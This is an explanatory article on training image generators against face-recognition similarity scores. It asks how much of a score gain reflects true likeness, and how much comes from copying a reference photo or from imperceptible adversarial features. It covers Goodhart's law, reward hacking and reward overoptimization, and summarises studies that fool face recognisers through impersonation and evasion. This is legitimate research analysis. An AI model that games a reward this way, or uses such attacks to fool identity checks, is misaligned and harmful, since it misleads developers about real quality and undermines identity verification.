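# Biometric recognition models as optimization targets: how much of the score gain is true likeness?

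## What a recognition model scores, and how the score becomes a goal

A biometric recognition model, or recogniser, is a neural network that tells people apart using samples such as photographs of faces or recordings of voices. It gives any two samples a similarity score, and a higher score means they are more likely to come from the same person. Phones, banks and border agencies use these scores to check identity. Developers of image, video and speech generators also use them in training. They train a generator to raise the score between its output and a given person, so that it learns to reproduce that person. The generator can raise the score by producing a better likeness, but also by copying one photograph or by adding patterns that affect the score without changing who people see. How much each of these contributes has to be tested empirically, and it depends on what the score measures.

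### From a photograph to a score

Face recognition runs in stages. A detector finds the face and a few landmarks on it, and the system then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, used five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Their network turns the crop into 512 numbers, the embedding. No single number stands for the length of the nose or the width of the jaw. What counts is the direction in which the whole list points, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such directions:

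$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\mathbf b\|}$$

Suppose two photographs have the simplified, three-number embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, −1). Multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. Each embedding has a Euclidean length of 3, so the score is 4/(3 × 3), or 0.44, which corresponds to an angle of 63.6°. A system with a threshold of 0.4 (66.4°) accepts the pair as one person, but one with a threshold of 0.5 (60°) rejects it. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the 0.4 threshold to match faces in group photographs to known people.

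Now suppose the last number of the second embedding changes from −1 to 0. The score rises to 0.71, the angle shrinks to 45°, and the pair passes either threshold. The arithmetic is the same whether that number changed because the nose now looks right, because the head is now tilted as in the first photograph, or because of a faint texture that no viewer would notice.

The threshold is a policy choice. NIST, the US standards institute that tests commercial recognisers, describes it as set by the owner of the verification system. A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. A higher threshold lowers this rate but makes the system fail more often to match a person with themselves. In one test NIST used a threshold that had given a false match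 rate of 0.00003, or three in 100,000, on mugshots of different people. The same threshold may give a different rate elsewhere, because false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) warned. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on its current test programme, still tabulates such differences. More importantly here, a false match rate describes ordinary photographs of different people, and it puts no bound on the score of an image that somebody has optimised to score highly.

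### What ArcFace training rewards

ArcFace is both a training method and the name for the recognisers that come out of it, and many developers of generators now use it as their yardstick. Training needs photographs with names attached; the largest set that Deng and colleagues describe in detail holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. The method gives each person a centre, a direction of their own in the space of embeddings. For a photograph of person *y*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

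$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph and the person's own centre, the other θ_j are the angles to everyone else's centres, and *s* is a scaling factor, which Deng and colleagues set to 64. Without *m* this is ordinary classification, in which the photograph has to lie closer to its own centre than to the others. The margin *m* makes the task harder by adding to the angle θ_y. At the published value of 0.5 radians, about 29°, a photograph 40° from its own centre counts as if it were 69° away, so training keeps pulling it toward that centre even after the classification is correct. This produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them. In one of their models, the average test photograph lay 28° from its person's centre, compared with 34° without the margin, and each centre was on average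 67° from its nearest neighbour.

The names are the only labels the loss uses. It assigns every photograph of a person to the same centre, so training pushes the network to discard pose, lighting and age. The loss also has no term for degree of resemblance, so a near-double and a complete stranger both count as someone else.

Recognition models do not completely discard differences in pose, lighting and age. Deng and colleagues found that gaps in pose and age markedly widen the angles between photographs of the same person. Their best model was right on 99.8% of pairs in a standard set of web photographs, 95.5% where the pairs differed in age and 92.1% where they differed in pose. (Individual humans scored 97.3%, 82.3% and 81.2%.) NIST's tests still have separate categories for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and for faces turned 45° or more, according to a March 2026 report in the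 trade publication Biometric Update. In the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built, two real photographs of one person score only 0.521 on average. Reproducing the pose and lighting of a reference photograph raises the score because both still affect the embedding.

### Uses of the score

Verification compares the score with a threshold to reach a yes or no. Researchers who evaluate a generator usually skip the threshold and report the average score between its outputs and photographs of the person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026), a benchmark from the company Phota Labs, reports both average scores and the share of outputs that would pass at a range of thresholds. It scores each output by its similarity to an "anchor", the average of the embeddings of several photographs of the person. In all these uses, the model scores an image that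 already exists.

Guidance uses the score while an image is being generated. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Between steps, a program can calculate which small changes to the unfinished picture would raise its similarity score with the target, and apply them. This affects only that picture and leaves the generator unchanged. The paper on the face-swapping method DiffFace, for example, has "facial guidance" in its title.

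Training goes further, because it changes the generator's weights and so every picture that it makes afterwards. An identity reward, meaning a similarity score used as a training signal, typically enters like this:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f(G_\theta),\,f(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

*G*_θ is the image the generator produces with weights θ, *x* is a photograph of the person, and *f* is the whole recognition pipeline from cropping to embedding. The first term is the generator's ordinary training loss. The second term falls as the similarity score rises, and λ sets how much that term counts. Xu and colleagues use λ = 0.1.

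*ID-Aligner* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bracketed term but calls the cosine a reward. It runs the generator from noise to a randomly chosen step, predicts the finished picture from there, detects and crops the face, and compares its embedding with that of the reference. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to video. It scores each generated frame against all the frames of a real video of the person, because a reward from one reference image encourages the generator to hold that image's expression. It also penalizes drift from the original model to guard against reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

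"Loss" and "reward" are close to interchangeable in these papers. Whether the training method has access to the recogniser's internals matters more. Some reinforcement-learning methods use only the final score. Chen et al. and Shen et al. instead compute gradients through the recogniser, which show the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. Those changes need not be visible to a person.

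### Three sources of a gain

Likeness here means resemblance to a person across ordinary photographs or recordings, as human observers judge it. The developers of these generators want likeness, and improving it can raise the score.

Copying means reproducing one photograph's pose, expression or lighting. A copied face looks like the person, but only as they looked at that moment, so the copy fails when a user asks for a laugh or a profile view. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly compared outputs with the reference photograph itself, so a perfect copy would get the highest possible score.

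An adversarial feature is a pattern that changes the recogniser's score without a matching change in the identity people see. A network can rely on regularities in its training images that help it classify images but that people do not perceive, so these patterns need not be random flaws.

One picture can contain all three, and the score combines them without showing how much each contributed. Researchers need a second measurement to separate them, and they have four to choose from.

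### What each check can miss

The natural test for copying is to compare the output with another photograph of the person. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, a perfect copy of the reference scores 1.000 against the reference but averages 0.521 against a second photograph. Their copying index takes the angle from the output to the second photograph and subtracts the angle from the output to the reference. That difference is divided by the angle between the two photographs, so a pure copy scores about +1 and an exact match with the second photograph scores −1. *AnyPhoto* (2026), on portraits of several people, also uses similarity to a second photograph as its main measure of identity. The test requires the two photographs to differ, so in *MYSTIQUE* (2026) Cheng, Hyde and colleagues generally excluded any test photograph with a similarity of 0.90 or more to one the generators had received. Even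 then, the test can miss an adversarial feature that pushes the embedding toward the person's centre, because such a feature raises the score against every photograph of that person, seen or unseen.

The usual test for adversarial features is to score the image with a held-out recogniser, one that took no part in producing it. If a pattern exploits a peculiarity of one network, the gain should shrink on another. Cheng and colleagues used a recogniser called AdaFace in training, so they report scores from ArcFace. The test depends on transfer, the extent to which a gain on one recogniser also appears on another. A gain that transfers could still be adversarial, because recognisers learn from similar photographs with the same kind of labels and may well share weaknesses. A held-out recogniser also does not detect copying if it compares the image with the same reference photograph.

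**Geometric measures** compare face shapes directly, without using face embeddings. Cheng and colleagues rendered 29 digital characters whose true shape they knew, then used several face-swapping methods to put one character's face on another's picture. The methods included their own, MYSTIQUE, and an older public one, InSwapper. They measured the distance between the resulting jawline and the correct one, in units of half the distance between the eyes. A second measure, the leak, is how closely the resulting jawline follows that of the character originally in the picture, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They measured recognition scores separately, on 240 pairs of real people.

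| Image | ArcFace score (real people) | Jawline distance (rendered) | Leak (rendered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, or correct character in other light | 0.677 | 0.024 | – |
| Different person | 0.011 | 0.128 | 1.00 |
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 0.116 | 0.81 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | 0.083 | 0.34 |

InSwapper scores higher than a genuine photograph of the person while leaving most of the other person's jawline in place. It also beats the genuine photograph under AdaFace, so checking with a second recogniser doesn't reveal the problem. These scores don't prove that InSwapper's pictures contain adversarial features, because it received the average of 24 embeddings. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any one photograph, so its output may lie nearer the person's centre than a single real photograph does. But the score is clearly a poor guide to the shape of the face. When Cheng and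 colleagues changed the training of their own model to suppress the leak, the leak fell from 0.82 to 0.33, while the recognition score barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.616.

Geometry also covers only part of a likeness. A face can have the right jawline and the wrong eyes, and the exact comparison requires a correct answer to compare against, which exists only for rendered characters. Cheng and colleagues also report a 3D shape error, but it responds mainly to the overall proportions of the face. When they altered only the jawline, the error hardly rose above its noise level.

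That leaves **human judges**, whose opinion defines likeness. Cheng and colleagues showed raters three photographs of the target and two unlabelled results, and asked which result looked more like the target. Raters chose MYSTIQUE in 98% of its trials against InSwapper, although InSwapper has the higher recognition score. Some of that margin probably reflects image quality rather than likeness. InSwapper generates faces at 128 pixels and MYSTIQUE at 256, and across the study the raters' answers on likeness and realism coincided in 87% of trials, which suggests that raters tend to favour the cleaner picture on likeness too. Agreement between raters was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ren and colleagues argue that a stranger can compare an image with the photographs provided but may not know the subtle traits that make it look like that person, so they accept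 judgements only from the subject and people who know the subject personally. A judge who has only the reference photograph could also reward a copy of it, as a recogniser does.

Because human studies are slow, some researchers have measured how closely recognisers agree with people and tried to train models that agree better. *PerFace* (Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues, 2025) used sets of three faces with the same hairstyle and skin tone, and compared each model's ranking of their similarities with human judgements. ArcFace agreed with people on 70.1% of the sets, where guessing would give about half. VGG Face, an older recogniser, agreed on 75.0%, although Deng and colleagues list it behind ArcFace at verification, with 98.95% against 99.8% on the same standard photographs. In this comparison, better verification did not mean better agreement with people about resemblance. *AlignFace* (Huang,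 Zhang and Lim, 2026) trained a similarity measure on human judgements and found that it matched them significantly better than existing general-purpose measures. It is more suitable for measuring likeness, but it is also a learned model, and a developer could train a generator against it in the same way.

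## Theory: why the score can rise without likeness

Several theories explain why a similarity score becomes a less reliable measure of likeness once a developer optimizes the score. Depending on the theory, likeness may improve more slowly than the score, stop improving, or get worse.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

ArcFace training pushes a network to disregard pose, lighting and age, in other words to be invariant to them. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a picture *x*. A small change *v* to the picture alters the score by about

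$$\nabla s(x)\cdot v$$

where ∇*s* is the gradient. If the network is fully invariant to that change, the product is zero, and a generator trained on the score gets no signal to avoid the change or undo it.

*Smooth-Swap* (Kim, Lee and Zhang, 2021) applies this argument to face shape. A person's face gets rounder or thinner with their weight, and Kim and colleagues argue that recognisers such as ArcFace discard this information so that all photographs of the person get one embedding. In face swapping, a second loss makes this worse. It is meant to preserve the pose and background of the picture that receives the new face, but in its usual form it penalizes any change to that picture, including a correct change of jawline. If the identity reward is too weak to counter this, the old jawline stays. That would explain the leaking jawlines that Cheng and colleagues measured. In Kim and colleagues'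 experiments, a generator trained with a less strictly invariant embedding matched face shape better than one trained with ArcFace.

Real recognisers are only partly invariant. Pose and age still affect their scores, so many of these errors get a weak penalty rather than none. Invariance can explain why errors remain in a high-scoring picture, but a change that has no effect on the score cannot raise it, so the part of a gain that does not reflect true likeness must have another cause.

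### Patterns that people do not see

An adversarial example is a picture with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give a wrong answer. Researchers had mostly treated such examples as flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real regularities in the data. In their definition a feature *f* turns a picture *x* into a number, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make:

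$$\mathbb E[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

A small example shows why training favours such features. Suppose a network has to tell Ann from Beth by two independent, normally distributed measurements. Jaw width averages +1 for Ann and −1 for Beth, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint skin texture averages +0.1 for Ann and −0.1 for Beth, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two measurements are equally informative, because the averages are two standard deviations apart on each. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its mean for Ann divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the jaw and 10 for the texture. This rule is right 92% of the time. If a picture of Beth is then changed along the gradient of the score, the texture moves ten times as far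 as the jaw and has ten times the weight. It therefore accounts for 100 of every 101 points of the gain, and the picture can score as Ann with almost no change to the jaw.

To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When the new classes were picked at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class was always replaced by the same other class, so whatever people could see in a picture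 consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the imperceptible changes that also holds in ordinary photographs.

Critics narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that faint traces of visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed-replacement version rules this out, because its visible features count against the right answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of a single network. They fooled a second network 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for standard examples, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues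 accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but noted that the ones without useful features failed to transfer between networks, as their theory would predict.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often adversarial pictures exploit quirks of a single network by checking whether each picture also changed the output of four other copies, trained from different random starting points. When the changes to the pictures were very small, a sizeable share exploited such quirks. Past a certain size, most changes altered features that the copies shared. The effect of the quirks was also fragile. After random cropping, rotation and colour shifts, about 86% of the pictures that did not transfer to the copies went back to their original class, while about 95% of the standard adversarial pictures kept the false class.

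Slight crops or colour shifts may therefore help a held-out recogniser detect gains that depend on one network's quirks. Recognisers probably share non-robust features, so a model trained in a different way might be a better check for gains that come from those. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained only one kind of feature, using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels. In the worst case of the four on CIFAR-10, robust features retained 79% of the accuracy achieved with natural pictures, while non-robust features retained 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

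It is not always clear whether a feature is adversarial or a bit of real likeness. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. On a face, the equivalent might be a trace of the person's eyebrow, too faint to matter to a viewer. Most of the evidence in this debate comes from photographs of objects and animals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds such features in medical images too, which makes them less likely to be a peculiarity of CIFAR-10. Whether the same holds for faces needs to be tested on face recognisers.

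### Picking the highest score

The score can overstate likeness even when nobody searches for hidden patterns. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 pictures of a person and keeps the one that scores highest. Write the score as *S* = *L* + *E*, where *L* is likeness and *E* is everything else that moves the score, including a pose that happens to match the reference photograph. If *L* and *E* are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected likeness of a picture with score *s* is

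$$\mathbb E[L\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(L)}{\operatorname{var}(L)+\operatorname{var}(E)}$$

The score gain divides between likeness and error in proportion to their variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general version of this formula.

Suppose a picture's score is the sum of its likeness, *L*, and an independent error, *E*, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures scores about 4.58 on average. Half of that, 2.29, is likeness, whereas choosing by likeness itself would give 3.24. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the winning score rises to 7.25, but only a fifth of it, 1.45, is likeness. A developer whose model has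 the larger error would therefore report a much higher score for a picture that looks less like the person.

The formula uses the variances among the candidate pictures, so the share depends on the generator as well as the recogniser. If all 1,000 pictures look about equally like the person but differ in pose, var(*L*) is small and selection mostly picks pictures whose pose matches the reference. The same recogniser would select better likenesses from a set that varied more in likeness.

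This kind of selection is still worth doing. With equal variances, raising the number of pictures from 1,000 to a million raises expected likeness from 2.29 to 3.44, and the formula never predicts that likeness will fall. Gao and colleagues point out that their measurements contradict this: the true quality of language-model answers first rose and then fell as they optimized a learned reward. Either the errors did not meet the formula's assumptions, or something besides selection affected quality.

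Both possibilities come under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. The selection effect is regressional Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. In causal Goodhart, the two are correlated in ordinary data, but raising the measure directly does not advance the goal, as when a generator raises the score by copying a pose. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure for their own ends, as an impostor at a face scanner would.

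### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose instead that one of the 1,000 pictures, regardless of its likeness, contains a pattern that adds 10 to its score. If the other variances are equal, that picture will almost always have the highest score, but its expected likeness is zero.

Heavy-tailed distributions, whose extremes die away more slowly than any exponential, produce this result without a planted outlier. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, stricter selection eventually brings the goal back to its unselected average. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal keeps growing as selection gets stricter.

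Likeness has an upper limit, because a picture cannot look more like someone than they do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze limited goals of this kind, using one spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the error is exponential, the goal rises to a plateau and further selection is useless, which they call weak Goodhart. When the error follows a power law, the goal rises and then falls back to where it started, which they call strong Goodhart. It falls because poor candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that are already large tend to overshoot in proportion to their size, so the very highest scores go to worse candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimization remains useful.

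A high correlation between score and goal gives limited protection. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. By the same rule, keeping one picture in 1,000 would require a correlation of 0.9999995.

A cosine similarity score never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, in which a generator stays arbitrarily close to its original behaviour but gets an unlimited average reward from rare, abnormal outputs. Penalties for drifting from the original generator, such as the one Shen and colleagues use, are therefore more promising for identity rewards than for unbounded ones. But the bound doesn't guarantee likeness. Two real photographs of one person may score only about 0.5, so an error of a few tenths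 could make a poor likeness score higher than a real photograph.

These results mostly assume that errors are independent of likeness, and without that assumption even mild errors can do harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which likeness is standard normal. Pictures within one standard deviation of average likeness have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. As the threshold rises, the selected pictures come almost entirely from the middle group, because only that group has large enough errors. Their likeness therefore stays within one standard deviation of average however strict the selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest and selection drives the goal down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, also finds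 that the outcome depends on how error and goal are related, as well as on the tails. There is some reason to fear a harmful relationship for faces, because a malformed face resembles nothing in a recogniser's training photographs and its score could be badly wrong.

### Searching beyond ordinary pictures

The best of 1,000 generated pictures is one the generator would have made anyway, whereas a gradient search creates new pictures and can combine thousands of tiny changes that would hardly ever occur together by chance.

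An ArcFace crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 colour values. Suppose that each value affects the score equally strongly, some upward and some downward, and that each changes by the same tiny amount. If the directions of change are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 194 times the effect of a single change, 194 being the square root of 37,632. If every change raises the score, the total is 37,632 times the effect of a single change, which is about 194 times what equally visible random noise would typically produce. The probability that random noise would get every direction right is 1 in 2^37,632. This calculation is a linear simplification, and real networks are nonlinear, but it shows why good behaviour on ordinary or noisy pictures is weak evidence about pictures that a gradient search constructs.

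Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe one way in which such errors arise inside a network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction **v**ᵢ of length 1, reading feature *j* from the internal representation **h** gives

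$$\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. Ordinary pictures activate only a few features, so the sum stays small. An optimizer can activate many unrelated features in combinations that natural pictures never contain, and their small overlaps all add to *j*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the same point using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many quantities from few measurements. The guarantees of compressed sensing cover random conditions but not adversarial ones.

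Face recognisers look like strong candidates for superposition. A 512-number embedding can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and the ArcFace training set described earlier has 85,000 people, so most of their centres must overlap with others. Superposition may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. In Stevinson and colleagues' simplest networks, the share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' feature arrangements became more similar. Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though a network can be vulnerable without it.

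The selection formula no longer applies once a search leaves the range of ordinary pictures, because its variances describe only those pictures. Whether likeness then falls depends on which new pictures the search can reach, and the error on them is unknown until someone measures it.

### When a higher score does bring a better likeness

Changing the recogniser can make a score gain more likely to reflect true likeness. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training picture and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Ilyas and colleagues found that, for normally distributed classes, this acts like extra uncertainty in every direction, which weakens faint features most. In the example of Ann and Beth, suppose for simplicity that it adds 1 to both variances. The weight of the jaw falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of the texture from 10 to 0.099. A step along the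 gradient now gets 96% of its gain from the jaw instead of 1%. Accuracy drops from 92% to 85%, which suggests why developers who want the best verification results might not train this way.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe experiments on image classifiers that show the same shift. When a program changes a picture's pixels to maximize an ordinary network's score for some class, the result is generally a grainy version of the original picture. With an adversarially trained network, the result looks strikingly like the class. They found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a different way of making classifiers robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse by training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and the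 networks became more robust.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation for why some models' gradients align with human perception. Realistic pictures occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If a classifier is insensitive to changes that lead out of that part, its gradients have to point along it, toward other realistic pictures. The gradients of robust classifiers also look similar to the directions in which a diffusion model removes noise.

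That similarity connects robust recognisers with the other main reason for optimism, the generator prior, which is what a generator has learned about realistic output. When an optimizer adjusts a generator's input instead of individual pixels, it can reach only pictures the generator can make. If the generator could vary the jaw in the example but not the texture, the whole gain would have to come from the jaw, even with the ordinary recogniser. The protection is weaker when an identity reward changes the generator's weights, because training can then degrade the prior itself. The ordinary generation loss and penalties for drift matter for this reason.

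Neither safeguard is complete. Robust classifiers give gradients that resemble a class, such as dogs, but two people may differ less than two kinds of animal, and training a network to ignore small changes could also make it ignore small differences between people. A generator prior excludes unrealistic pictures, but non-robust features occur in real photographs, so a good generator may have learned to produce them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which such features appear to mislead ordinary classifiers, while robust ones do better. Copying the pose and lighting of the reference photograph gets past both safeguards even more easily, because the resulting picture is realistic and visibly matches the reference.

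## Laboratory tests: adversarial examples against face recognition

Most of the experiments behind these theories used photographs of objects and animals. Researchers have also attacked face recognisers by altering a photograph or generating a new face so that its similarity score with a particular person changes. They count how often the new score crosses the recogniser's threshold. Some also test the images on other recognisers, and a few show them to people.

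An attack aims at either impersonation or evasion. Impersonation raises the score with a chosen target above the threshold, although people who look at the picture do not see the target. Evasion, which some papers call dodging or obfuscation, lowers the score with the person's own photographs below the threshold, although people still recognise the person. Impersonation more closely resembles an identity reward that goes wrong, since in both cases the score rises without likeness. Evasion shows that a good likeness can get a poor score.

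Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the recogniser, from black-box attacks, where the attacker works with other models and hopes that the result transfers. A developer who trains a generator on a recogniser's gradients has white-box access. The success rate on the attacked model therefore corresponds to the score in training, and the success rate on models not used in the attack corresponds to a check with a held-out recogniser.

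The gap between those two rates is the most useful number in these studies because it gives a rough minimum for how much of a gain is specific to one model. As with any held-out check, the remaining success could come from true likeness or from adversarial features that the models share.

These attack studies show how far a score can move without likeness when someone is trying to move it. They don't measure how much of a developer's gain is adversarial. Attackers look for adversarial features on purpose, and they usually require the original face to stay as it was, which prevents them from raising the score through true likeness. Developers of generators don't impose that constraint, so their gains can also come from true likeness.

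### Impersonation

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, edited 1,332 face photographs with a diffusion model so that recognisers would take each one for one of four target people. They used four recognisers. Each in turn served as the unseen model while the other three guided the edits, and the thresholds were the scores at which each model wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different people. On average the unseen recogniser accepted 86% of the edited photographs as the target. It accepted 26% of photographs altered with a standard noise attack, and 4.6% of unaltered ones. (That last figure is well above the nominal 1%, which fits NIST's warning that a threshold can give a different false match rate on other photographs.)

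The noise transferred very unevenly. On the larger of the two photograph collections, it fooled two of the unseen recognisers 37% and 44% of the time. It fooled FaceNet, a recogniser design from 2015, 1.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unaltered photographs. The diffusion edits still fooled FaceNet 80% of the time.

The diffusion edits may have an advantage because a generator prior restricts the changes to realistic ones, and realistic adversarial features may be more likely to affect every recogniser. Or the edits may have made the faces look somewhat more like the targets, in which case some of the success is likeness. Wang, Lu and colleagues assessed the pictures with measures of image quality, which do not show whom people would see in them. They also report success rates only for the unseen recognisers, so their results do not show how much of the effect was lost in transfer.

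A second study avoids part of this ambiguity. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tried to generate realistic new faces that a recogniser would match to a target but that differed from the target in an obvious attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. An attempt counted as a success only if the face passed the threshold and showed the chosen attribute. Across combinations of attribute, generator and photograph collection, success rates ranged from 80% to 99.9% on the attacked model and from 28% to 99.9% on two other recognisers.

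In the best cases, the attack worked almost as well on another model. The faces may have had some resemblance to their targets, since a picture of a woman that matches a man can still have his eyes or nose. Few people would accept such a picture as a portrait of him, but two recognisers not used in the attack often matched it to him. This is the most worrying result in the attack literature for identity rewards, because the pictures are realistic generated faces rather than photographs with added noise.

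The same experiment shows how much a transfer rate depends on the threshold. In the worst case, Kim, Paik and colleagues tested the faces at three thresholds, each taken from a different standard benchmark. Success on the unseen recogniser was 28%, 41% and 46% at the three thresholds, while on the attacked recogniser it only ranged from 88% to 89%. This is probably because the faces cleared the attacked model's threshold by a wide margin, while many of their scores on the unseen model were close to its threshold.

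### Matching two people at once

It might seem that a picture which now matches the target must have stopped matching the original person. A simplified example shows why this is not so. Suppose the embeddings of the two people are at right angles, so that they score 0 with each other, and an attack turns the picture's embedding by an angle φ away from the original person and toward the target. Its scores are then

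$$s_{\text{original}}=\cos\varphi,\qquad s_{\text{target}}=\sin\varphi$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the picture passes as the target once φ exceeds 17.5°, but it still passes as the original person until φ reaches 72.5°. Between those angles, the recogniser accepts it as both. The target's score is higher than the original person's only beyond 45°.

The results of Wang, Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. Besides testing pairs, they searched for each edited face in a gallery containing another photograph of the original person, photographs of 499 others and the four targets. The edited faces passed as the target in 86% of the pair tests, but the target ranked first in only 35% of the gallery searches and in the top five in 84%. In most searches somebody else matched better, probably the original person.

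In a small early test, *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) altered a portrait of Albert Einstein to match a randomly chosen person, and succeeded in all ten trials. It also succeeded in all ten separate trials of avoiding a match with a given photograph. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) said that few papers had examined how these two goals are connected, and proposed a way to pursue both in one picture.

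Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, then measured the difference on a larger scale. Their program adds make-up to a photograph, following a written description, to evade recognition. They tested it on photographs of 200 people with four recognisers, again leaving one out each time and setting the threshold at a 1% false match rate. The unseen recogniser failed to match 85% of the faces with added make-up to the right person, compared with 12% of the unaltered faces. Four earlier methods, most of them designed for impersonation, caused failure rates between 19% and 50% in the same test, so success at impersonation was a poor guide to success at evasion.

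A developer who sees similarity to the target rise therefore learns little about what remains of any other face. In face swapping, the starting picture shows another person, whose likeness may remain in the embedding as well as in visible features such as the jawline.

### Evasion, and what people saw

Evasion studies usually assume that people still recognise the altered face. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *StyleAT*. They took 372 pairs of photographs, each showing the same person twice, and edited one photograph in each pair until recognisers stopped matching it to the other. They used seven recognisers, with thresholds set at a 1% false match rate. One attack used a face generator, StyleGAN3, and was limited to changes the generator can produce. The other, an existing method called DiffPrivate, used a diffusion model.

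Before the attacks, the recognisers matched at least 97% of the pairs. With the strongest StyleGAN edits, the attacked models matched about 46% of pairs in one photograph collection and 37% in the other. With the strongest diffusion edits, they matched about 36% and 16%, respectively.

Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. People said yes to about 85% of the unaltered same-person pairs. At the strongest settings, they said yes to 33% of the pairs with StyleGAN edits and 47% of those with diffusion edits.

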